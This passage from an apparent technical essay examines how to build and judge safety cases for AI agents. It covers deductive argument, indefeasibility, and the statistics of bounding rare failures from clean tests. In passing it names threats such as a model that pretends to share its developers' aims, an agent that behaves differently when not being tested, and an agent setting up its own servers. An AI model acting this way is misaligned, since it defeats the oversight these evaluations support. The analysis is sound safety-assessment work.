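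The example leaves out nearly everything on the operator's list. It does not define the score or specify whether it refers to a task, a month or a year of use. It also gives no sample size, which could determine whether the system passes. If the score of 0.18 is the proportion of test cases that went wrong, it could come from 9 failures in 50 cases or 90 in 500. The upper 95% confidence bound would be about 0.29 with 50 cases, which misses the 0.25 threshold, and about 0.21 with 500, which meets it. The example also gives no reason why 0.25 is tolerable, and does not show whether the test cases resembled real ones or whether the field data came from the same version of the system.

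The example is only a short illustration, and the method itself is stricter. Its pattern for thresholds involves defining each measure, addressing uncertainty and justifying the threshold. But Lee and colleagues found that poorly specified acceptance criteria were a recurring fault in the studies they reviewed, and anyone who copies their example will repeat that fault.

Lee and colleagues' longer case study has related problems. A government body replaced one of the two people who score each tender with an AI model. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two humans, against a limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one. But if the percentages refer to tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. The limit is also well above the human figure, so a process with 4.9% inconsistency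 would have met it despite being clearly worse than two humans. The study also can't show whether the scores are right, because no tender has a known correct score and two reviewers can agree on a bad decision.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and diagrams of the safety case without most of the work that is supposed to come first. Safety engineers start by defining the system and its setting. They then list the hazards (potential sources of harm) and estimate how likely and how severe each is. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and ask whoever is responsible to accept the remaining risk. This work continues from early design until the system is retired, and the safety case records it.

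Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI papers treat hazards inconsistently. They give the example of a system that pursues a wrongly specified goal, which is a well-known hazard. Some AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and it is unclear at what point this hazard would fall within their scope. Feakins and colleagues also warn that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers do not also adopt those industries' methods.

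They find a fault in the template by Goemans and colleagues, which places evidence directly beneath its claim about novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. The criticism is fair, and writing out the argument would probably have exposed a worse problem. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These might limit the damage from a novel attack, but they do not show that the model cannot help with one. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could occur faster than monitoring can catch it.

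Feakins and colleagues give their own example in GSN. It covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their example is also only a sketch, and it uses published research in place of evidence about a particular system.

The AI researchers have a good defence on some points. A pump has one purpose and a short list of hazards, whereas a general-purpose model has neither. Lee and colleagues note that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard at the design stage. An inability argument helps with this, because a model that cannot manage the easiest attacks probably cannot manage many that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues present their template as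 a proof of concept, and suggest that standard hazard analyses could support its list of risks. The criticism that AI safety cases argue only from tests at the end also doesn't apply to the debate sketch, where the main evidence concerns training. Feakins and colleagues credit the AI work with valuable ideas about deployment, and expect that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to frontier AI.

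Habli and colleagues separate safety cases about a model's capabilities, written without a particular use in mind, from those about a system in a known setting. The defence works for the first kind. The operator's agent has a known job and a fixed set of commands, so the operator has no good reason to skip hazard analysis. An engineer could go through the commands one at a time and ask how each might fail and what would follow, a method called failure mode and effects analysis. A wrong change of address could send a bank card to a stranger. A bad merge could destroy two customers' histories. The engineer might also ask why the agent needs a command for permanent deletion, and removing it would protect customers more than running another 30,000 test tasks.

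### Signs of a badly laid out case

Hawkins describes three common failings in safety cases. Authors look for evidence that the system is safe and neglect evidence that it is not. They write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer change anything, or they treat it as paperwork. Each failing leaves signs in the case. For example, a case with no defeaters probably had an author who did not look for any, and a case whose claims never led to a change in the system was probably written too late. Hawkins recommends looking for challenges to each level of the argument before adding the next, when the author has less to lose by finding one.

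Authors can also check the tree. An item is padding if deleting it would leave the argument just as strong. If the evidence could be exactly as described and the claim above it still false, the tree is missing an argument or a side claim, as with the novel cyberattacks. A number without a unit, a sample size or a reason for its threshold leaves open the same questions as the score of 0.18.

Hawkins also wants authors to keep *risk arguments* separate from *confidence arguments*. A risk argument concerns what causes a hazard and what prevents it. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, such as the quality of a testing tool or the competence of the staff. Mixing the two produces long, rambling cases in which the reader loses sight of the hazard.

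By this standard, much of the operator's list is a confidence argument. Careful scoring, random sampling and independent tasks are reasons to trust the test results, but none of them stops the agent from deleting a record. Only a few items limit the harm, such as the cap on how many records one command can change. The operator should put these in a separate list, arranged by hazard. If that list is very short, the operator has measured the danger but done little to reduce it.

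## Whether the argument has to be deductive

The step from 30,000 clean tasks to the millions that the agent will handle in service remains uncertain, however neatly the operator lays out its list. Some safety engineers want no inductive steps above the level of the evidence. They would have the operator reword its argument so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion.

### The case for deductive steps

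Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer, and John Rushby, a computer scientist, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask for reasoning that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". Suppose the operator argues that its agent is safe because engineers have dealt with all eight hazards on their list. This step is inductive because there may be a ninth hazard. To make it deductive, the operator has to add a side claim that the list is complete, and a reviewer will then want to know who drew up the list and how.

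Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that if the claims below a step merely suggest the claim above it, either the step is a fallacy or a claim is missing, and the gap may conceal a safety flaw. They call their standard *natural language deductivism*. The author writes the argument in ordinary words and the reader judges it as a proof, except that the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", which means the conclusion is no better than that either. (The name began as a criticism, meant to stress that informal arguments don't really work this way. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it "with pride".)

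*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) gives two practical reasons for rejecting inductive steps. First, safety cases are too large to take in whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. To check a deductive step, a reviewer only has to ask whether the claims below it are enough to establish its conclusion. An inductive step leaves a gap, and if something elsewhere in the case is supposed to fill it, the reviewer can't check the step alone. Second, nobody can estimate the size of the gap, because authors who knew what was missing would have added it, and without knowing what it is they can't tell how much it matters.

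This last reason is weaker for test results than for most evidence. If the operator draws its test tasks at random, it can use a confidence bound to measure the gap between the sample and the stream of tasks it came from. Rushby is right about the rest of the gap, because the operator cannot use sampling theory to find out whether its agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

### Belief that no new fact would overturn

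Bloomfield and Rushby also want belief in the top claim to be *indefeasible*. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this idea from epistemology and introduces it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that shows two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a reason for her belief, but she is right only by luck, and she would lose that reason if anyone told her the clock had stopped. An operator is in the same position if its agent happens to be safe but its test accounts were read-only copies.

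A belief is indefeasible if no new information would overturn it or, more realistically, if we cannot imagine any that would. Some doubts may remain, as long as the author has identified them and is confident they would not change the decision. Authors and reviewers can also use this criterion to decide when to stop.

Rushby argues that testing can meet this standard even though a sample always leaves something out. He distinguishes two ways evidence can fail. *Graduated* defeat is a matter of degree, as when there were too few tests and more would help. *Noetic* defeat undermines the whole basis of the evidence. If the tested software is not the software in use, for example, the tests provide no support. Authors must eliminate noetic defeaters but need only manage graduated ones. For the operator, having too few tasks to show a rate of 1 in 100,000 is a graduated problem, while using read-only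 accounts in the tests would be a noetic one.

Ruling out every noetic defeater is much harder for an AI agent than for a reactor's shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby require near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands a large language model nearly that well. Their 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional computer systems, and Rushby acknowledges that software with an opaque, learned structure challenges the predictability that current assurance methods depend on. An operator therefore claims too much if it says that no credible new fact about its agent could change the decision.

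### Evidence that crosses a threshold

Deduction needs premises, and test results can't logically prove them. Rushby therefore divides the argument into two layers. In the bottom layer, *evidential steps* connect evidence with claims about the world, and people judge these steps by the weight of the evidence. Once that weight crosses a threshold of credibility, the safety case's author treats the claim as a settled fact. In the top layer, *reasoning steps* combine the settled facts by ordinary logic. This confines all the uncertainty to the bottom layer, and Rushby accepts that the argument as a whole is still inductive.

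Rushby weighs evidence with the same two probabilities that go into a likelihood ratio. One measure that he discusses, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

where E is the evidence and C the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that would be about as likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Rushby tries it on a software test with invented figures. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, partly because the testers have an unreliable way of judging the results, and the measure comes to 0.49. If the testers go ahead only when they are confident that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes just 13% of the time and the measure rises to 0.76. The improvement comes from better grounds for trusting the results, without any extra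 testing.

Rushby leaves the threshold to human judgement and lets it vary from claim to claim. For a less dangerous system, he would lower the thresholds but still keep the logic free of gaps. He concedes that this could be seen as no different from allowing weaker reasoning steps. He defends his preference as pragmatic, because reviewers can check deductive steps rigorously but have no rigorous way to check inductive ones.

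Barrett and colleagues, who apply Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, read the standard less strictly. They consider a safety case logically sound if its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps all cross a preset threshold of probability or credibility. In one of their examples, a developer has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking a dangerous model offline. The test supports a claim about how the procedure will work in a real emergency, given a side claim that the test was representative. They call this step inductive and accept it, though they also suggest a defeater, that staff under pressure might not follow the procedure.

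The two readings are close in practice, since Rushby would also allow an inductive step from evidence to a claim. They differ if an author relies on the softer wording for a step higher in the argument, such as "the agent was safe in the test, so it is probably safe in service". A threshold is no use for that step unless somebody can say how probable the conclusion is.

### The same argument, written twice

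Written as an inductive leap, the operator's argument is short:

> The agent completed 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure. Therefore it is probably safe to let it handle customers' accounts.

Written as a deduction, it looks like this:

1. The record covers every test task that the operator ran, 30,000 in all, and shows no serious failure. *(Evidence)*
2. The trials were independent. *(Side claim)*
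3. The checking software would have reported any serious failure. *(Side claim)*
4. The test was representative, meaning that the operator drew the tasks at random from those the agent will face, and that the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. *(Side claim)*
5. Therefore, an agent that fails seriously on more than 1 task in 10,000 in service would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. *(Conclusion)*

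Anyone who accepts the first four lines has to accept the fifth, because only arithmetic separates them (the binomial bound).

The wording of the first line matters. Bloomfield and Rushby build a similar case for a system tested at random, starting from the claim that it "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored, so they change the claim to N successive successes and no other failures. An operator that ran 40,000 tasks and reported only 30,000 clean ones could truthfully have used the original wording. Bloomfield and Rushby also add claims about the scoring and the test procedure. Where they are unsure that they have listed every doubt, they add an unsupported claim labelled "other doubts" to keep the gap visible.

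The deductive version shows two weaknesses that the word "safe" hides. First, the conclusion is about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the operator needs 1 in 100,000. Second, it is about how an agent that fails more often than that would probably have done in the test, not about how often this agent fails. To conclude that this agent fails on at most 1 task in 10,000, the operator can either follow Rushby and accept the claim because the evidence is weighty enough, or supply a prior and calculate a probability. The calculation is deductive, but the prior is a new premise, which a reviewer may reject.

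Rewriting the argument does not reduce the uncertainty. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of each of the three side claims, and the doubts are independent. The chance that at least one side claim is false is then 27%. The engineer had the same doubts about the inductive version, where the word "probably" covered all of them. In the deductive version, people can work on them separately. If engineers test the checking software by deleting records on purpose and become 99% sure that it works, the chance that something is wrong falls to about 20%. That improvement comes from the new evidence, though someone may have looked for the evidence because of the new wording.

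### Relocating the induction

Graydon makes a similar point about hazards in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. If the premises are that engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with those they found, the argument that they have dealt with all hazards is inductive. Changing the first premise to "engineers have identified all hazards" makes the argument deductive, but Graydon says this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

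Rushby insists that replacing an inductive step with a side claim is not a trick, because the author then has to give evidence that the list of hazards is close to complete. This evidence includes the method of analysis, how diligently people applied it and how well it has worked in the past. An inductive step would let the author leave this unjustified. Rushby's reply is good when the side claim is specific, but an author can make any argument deductive by adding the premise "if the test was clean, the agent is safe". Graydon gives an example of the same abuse, a rule that software will meet its deadlines if people have reviewed its code and it has passed its unit tests. The rule is false, even though the logic of the argument is valid. Deductive form is worth having only if each side claim is narrow enough for someone to investigate.

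Graydon mainly criticizes the proposal to write safety arguments in symbolic logic so that software can check them. He surveyed twenty papers that made such proposals and found no substantial evidence that it helps. A proof checker finds errors of logical form. An earlier review of three safety arguments had found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, including wrong reasons and missing evidence, but none of the kinds was strictly an error of form. Graydon's example is a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a computer correctly deduces that Desert Bank is next to a river. The meaning of "serious failure" could change in the same way if the checking software counts only deleted records and the top claim covers all irreversible harm, and a proof checker would not detect the change.

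Symbols also exclude readers who never learned formal logic, such as managers and safety assessors. Natural language deductivism avoids this problem because its arguments are written in ordinary words, but Graydon's complaint about evidence still applies to it. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2020 that they had used their ideas "with some success" in training engineers and managers, but this does not show that reviewers find more flaws in deductive safety cases than in inductive ones.

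### Keeping "presumably" and "unless"

Other critics think deductive logic is the wrong tool. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, call classical logic inadequate for safety arguments, citing uncertainty and the fact that new information can overturn a conclusion. They prefer a pattern devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Following it, the operator would start from its data, the 30,000 clean tasks, and conclude that *presumably* the agent fails on at most 1 task in 10,000. It would add a warrant, the general rule that justifies this step: results from a random sample carry over to the tasks it was drawn from. It would support the warrant with backing, such as sampling theory and the sampling record. Finally, it would list rebuttals: *unless* the accounts were read-only, or the agent recognised the test.

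Logicians call such reasoning *defeasible*. New information can defeat the conclusion even though every premise is still true, whereas rejecting the conclusion of a deductive argument requires rejecting a premise. Defeasible reasoning is attractive because an author need not foresee every exception. Rushby discusses the difficulty of foreseeing them in science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of possible exceptions is endless.

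Rushby answers by listing the known exceptions, adding a side claim that no others matter, and defending that claim with evidence. He accepts inductive steps while a case is being built and recommends that reviewers look for defeaters, but he wants the finished argument to be deductive. He thinks Toulmin's approach is better suited to religion or ethics, where people may disagree about basic principles.

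The choice between a deductive argument and Toulmin's pattern matters less to the operator than either side suggests. Each "unless" in Toulmin's pattern becomes a side claim in the deductive version, so the two contain nearly the same information. The advantage of the deductive version is that somebody must take responsibility for the list of exceptions being complete. If nobody can, leaving the "unless" open is more honest than making a confident side claim. Where sampling theory can supply a figure, a qualifier such as "presumably" is a poor substitute for it.

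*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes *eliminative argumentation*, in which the safety case's author instead tries to refute every reason why the top claim could be false. This suits a clean test, where most of the doubts concern the test itself, but it depends on the author having thought of every reason.

### Many premises, each nearly certain

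The *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, causes more trouble for Rushby's thresholds. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If 99% is enough to accept a statement as settled, we may accept that the first ticket will lose, that the second will, and so on through all 1,000. By ordinary logic, these statements together imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

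A safety case that accepts claims one at a time and then joins them by logic can go wrong in the same way. The operator's list has fourteen lower-level statements. Someone who is 95% sure of each, with independent doubts, should be only 49% sure that all fourteen are true. If the doubts are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. To guarantee 95% however the doubts are related, the operator would need to be about 99.6% sure of every statement. (Barrett and colleagues reach a similarly demanding figure for a fragment with seven components.)

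Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend such calculations, either multiplying the confidence in each claim or adding up the doubts. They withdrew that advice for general use in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), because confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument. They point out that an author may have different reasons for putting several claims under one step. For example, testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) can both support the claim that a program is correct, and having both should raise confidence in it.

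This reply is sound for evidence that overlaps, but it doesn't apply to the operator's deduction. The deduction needs independent trials, correct scoring and a representative test, and if any one of them is missing, the bound has no basis. The 49% is a floor for confidence in the conclusion, since an agent can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, but a safety case should not count on being right by luck, as Alice was about the time.

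The operator can still use thresholds if it keeps track of the doubts that remain after a claim has passed. It should record its confidence in each premise, add up the doubts as a check, and set a higher threshold for each premise when there are many. If an argument needs all fourteen of its premises, for example, 95% confidence in each is too low.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious response to the weakness of testing is to prove that a system is safe. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

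Such a proof covers every input the model allows, including those a hostile customer invents to break the system. A test can't do this, because it measures an average over a sample, and an attacker looks for the exceptions. The operator could prove that the software between its agent and the database never passes on a command that changes more than one customer's record. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, this limit holds however badly the agent behaves.

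Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, lists four claims that together establish that a system will do what its customer wants:

- The requirements match the customer's intent.
- The assumptions describe the world correctly.
- The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
- The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Proof can help with claims about the specification and the implementation, because those claims relate one document to another. It can't establish what the customer intended or what the world is like. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Cliff Jones, a pioneer of mathematical methods for software, who wrote that whether a formal specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

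The operator's proof would assume that the database behaves as the model describes and that the agent has no other route to the data. It would also not show whether the customer wanted the one deletion that the software allowed, since the model doesn't include customers' wishes. The operator could add those wishes to the model as probabilities, and a proof might then yield a failure rate. But someone would have to estimate the probabilities from data about real customers, so the case would again need a linking assumption.

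AI has made proofs much easier to obtain, and by 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. If AI can also easily write proofs about ordinary software, operators should prove much more about the permissions and limits they set for their agents. They would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks it.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to check that the formal definitions match what the operator intends and what happens in the world. Mathematicians can compare the formal statement of a conjecture with the conjecture itself, which is also mathematics, but the operator has to compare a formal definition of "harmful action" with what happens to its customers. If an AI writes both the definition and the proof, a person still has to examine the definition, because a valid proof may rely on one that leaves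 out real harms.

### What to demand of a statistical case

An author whose main evidence is a set of test results should make the steps above the evidence deductive. Most of those steps are arithmetic or definitions, so this takes little extra work, and it brings out side claims that are often the ones that most need checking. The author should still state the conclusion as a probability and show the inductive step from the test record to the agent's failure rate, with its confidence level and any prior. Writing the whole argument in symbols would lose readers for no proven benefit, so proof is better kept for software with a precise specification.

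It is reasonable to require indefeasibility for facts about the test itself. The operator can find out whether the accounts were live, whether the checking software works and whether the tested version is the one in service, so it should leave none of them in doubt. But the requirement is too strict for the claim that the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. The operator has no evidence for that claim yet, so it should mark the claim as unsupported and state in advance what observations in service would lead it to switch the agent off.

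## How many tests support a small failure rate

If an agent fails on a proportion p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound from a clean test is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

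p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The more obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is useless for a harm that nobody has seen yet, because it gives that harm a probability of zero (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

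With n at 30,000, it gives the operator's bound of about 1 in 10,000, or a hundred serious failures a month. To support 1 in 100,000, it would need about 299,600 tasks, all of them clean. A rate ten times lower always takes ten times as many tests. Extra confidence is cheaper: going from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, so it takes only about half as many tests again. (Some software reports two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% error at each end. On that basis the 30,000 tasks support only 1 in 8,100, so a safety case should specify which kind of bound it uses.)

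An advisory annex to IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures for software that acts on demand. To qualify for the strictest safety level at 95% confidence, existing software needs a history of about 300,000 demands without a failure. At 99% confidence, it needs about 460,000.

At ten cents a task, running 299,600 tasks costs about $30,000, which is not much for a business of this size. If a single failure could ruin the company and the operator needed to show a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the same method would cost about $300 million.

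A test of 299,600 tasks is also hard to pass. An agent that fails on exactly 1 task in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. The chance is 37% for an agent that fails a third as often, and 74% for one that fails a tenth as often. An operator that requires a test with no failures will therefore reject many agents that are good enough.

### When the test finds a failure

The *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934, extends the calculation to tests with failures. If the test produced k failures, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%. For one failure, the equation is

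(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

where the two terms are the chances of no failures and of exactly one. The solution is about 4.74/n. If one of the operator's 30,000 tasks had ended in a deleted record, the bound would be about 1 in 6,300, or 158 serious failures a month.

| Failures in the test | Upper 95% bound | Bound from 30,000 tasks | Tasks needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
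| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 10,000 | 299,600 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 6,300 | 474,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 4,800 | 629,600 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 3,900 | 775,400 |

The textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, does not work here because it runs from zero to zero when there are no failures. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably AI agents operate networks, avoids this interval for that reason.

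The operator can use the last column to plan a larger test that allows a few failures. Suppose the operator runs 775,400 tasks and accepts the agent if it fails three or fewer. An agent three times safer than necessary has a 74% chance of passing, twice its chance in the test that allows no failures. The operator has to fix the number of tasks and the failure limit in advance, because the bound no longer holds if the operator stops testing when the results look good.

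Engineers who repair an agent after a failure can't continue the earlier test count, because the repaired agent is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. This is a serious worry with AI models because retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it handles unrelated tasks.

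Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Comparing two versions

Showing that one version of a system is safer than another takes far more tests than bounding either version's failure rate. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose a new version of the agent cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The operator would need about 3.7 million tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only 300,000 tasks each, the operator would expect about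 three failures from the old version and one or two from the new, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

A clean test after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update was harmless. If the update doubled the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the agent would still have a 55% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a serious failure.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps somewhat, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same network faults under each interface it compares, and looks at the cases where one interface led to damage and the other didn't. But if neither version fails, there are no such cases.

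### What a clean benchmark can rule out

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur, a security researcher, asks how much a clean test should shift belief between a dangerous failure rate, p, and a safe one half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100,000, the operator's 30,000 tasks give a ratio of 0.86, so the odds that the agent is dangerous fall by only 14%. One failure would have raised them by about 72%.

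Kaur then calculates that if a developer can run at most N tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger when the dangerous failure rate is below about 1.4/N. Kaur uses a limit of 100,000 tests, which puts the boundary at about 1 in 72,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The boundary is useful for planning, but it depends on the number of tests, the strength of evidence required and the ratio between the safe and dangerous rates. A limit of 100,000 tests may be realistic when people have to read every answer. The operator has software to check its results, so it could probably run three times as many, which would lower the boundary. The boundary rises if the developer wants stronger evidence: 100,000 tests can cut the odds tenfold only for dangerous rates above about 1 in 22,000. If the safe rate is a tenth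 of the dangerous one instead of half, the boundary falls because the two are easier to tell apart.

The table below shows the chance that a system with a given failure rate will complete testing without a failure, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. The column for 30,000 tests is the operator's, calculated the same way.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 30,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
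|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 74.1% | 36.8% |

As with the confidence level, none of these percentages is the probability that a system which has passed the test is that bad.

Kaur also audited eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven are large enough for a run with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, which takes 299 tests. None can rule out 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000. The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

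Kaur assumed these failure rates, based on published estimates, and applied the same ones to every suite. The audit therefore measures only the size of each suite, so a large suite of badly chosen questions would do well. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether a model refuses any of 250 safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit does show that nobody should cite a clean run on a suite of this size as evidence about rare harms.

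In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as a claim that the model's success rate is below a stated threshold, and derive exact tests of that claim. They examined published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims made alongside them. Most company policies contain no numerical threshold, so this finding depends on which threshold a reader infers from the wording.

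Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider testing for several capabilities at once. If a developer runs five separate tests and computes a 95% bound from each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 25%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to compute each bound at 99%, which takes about 50% more tests. The operator doesn't need this correction if it checks every task for every kind of serious failure. A record with no failures then bounds the combined rate at 1 in 10,000, and the rate of any single kind can't exceed the combined rate.

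### Tests that share a template

Testers often write a few hundred or a few thousand templates and fill in different names, dates and amounts. If the agent gets one version of a template right, it will probably get the others right too, so ten related tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of tasks per template and r is the correlation between results within a template. At r = 0 the tasks are as good as unrelated, and at r = 1 all the tasks from a template succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With 10 tasks per template and r at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The operator's 30,000 tasks then count for about 15,800, and the bound rises to about 1 in 5,300. With 25 tasks per template they count for only about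 8,800.

The simple correction is an approximation. Kaur recommends reporting a bound from a model that allows the failure rate to vary between templates, such as the beta-binomial. With 10 tasks per template and the same correlation, that model gives the operator a bound of about 1 in 7,000, so the simple correction is too conservative here.

Estimating r is harder. A test with no failures contains no information about r, because every result is the same. The operator could estimate it from minor errors, such as badly formatted addresses, but serious failures may cluster more tightly. If an agent misunderstands a template badly enough to delete a record, it may well do so in all ten tasks that use the template. In the worst case, with r at 1, the tasks count as only 3,000 independent tests, which can support a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Without good evidence for a lower correlation,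 counting templates is safer than counting tasks. Drawing tasks at random from real customers' requests mostly avoids the problem.

When a test produces failures, statistical models can use them to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of system ability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one family of such models. According to NIST, these models give accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods and measure uncertainty more efficiently, but they rely on more assumptions about the data.

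### Repeating the same prompt

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, it still has an 86% chance of giving three safe answers in a row. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks hide this kind of failure because they usually collect only one answer per prompt.

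Broadwater first sampled the same prompts 100 times each. About 5.5% of the answers were failures at a temperature of zero, and 7.6% were failures at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Broadwater then tested four models on about 225 prompts. The models performed similarly when judged on up to three answers per prompt, but their failure rates varied substantially when each prompt was sampled 20 to 100 times.

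If the operator draws 30,000 fresh tasks at random and runs each one once, the results already reflect both the variety of tasks and the randomness of the agent, so it does not need to rerun old tasks. Running 300 tasks a hundred times each would also produce 30,000 results, but they would provide a lot of evidence about those 300 tasks and very little about any others. Repetition is useful for investigating a suspicious task, or when an attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

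The effect of repeated attempts depends on what an attacker, or an AI agent pursuing a harmful goal, loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that break a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this still allows a success rate of about 9% at every milestone.

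If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test record supports the 1% limit for just 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the agent never being more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, so they don't apply to an agent that learns from its mistakes.

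### Mistakes in scoring

The bounds so far assume that the checking software reports every serious failure. If it catches only a proportion s of them, a test with no reported failures bounds only the rate of detected failures, and the bound on all serious failures becomes 3/(sn). If the software catches half of the serious failures, the operator's 30,000 tasks support a bound of only 1 in 5,000.

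The operator can measure s by causing failures on purpose. If engineers delete 50 records and the software reports all 50, the exact clean-test bound for its miss rate is 5.8%. Combining the two results gives a failure rate of at most about 1 in 9,400, with at least 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong. This works only if the deliberate deletions resemble real ones. If the software never detects some kind of damage, the test puts no limit on how often that damage occurs.

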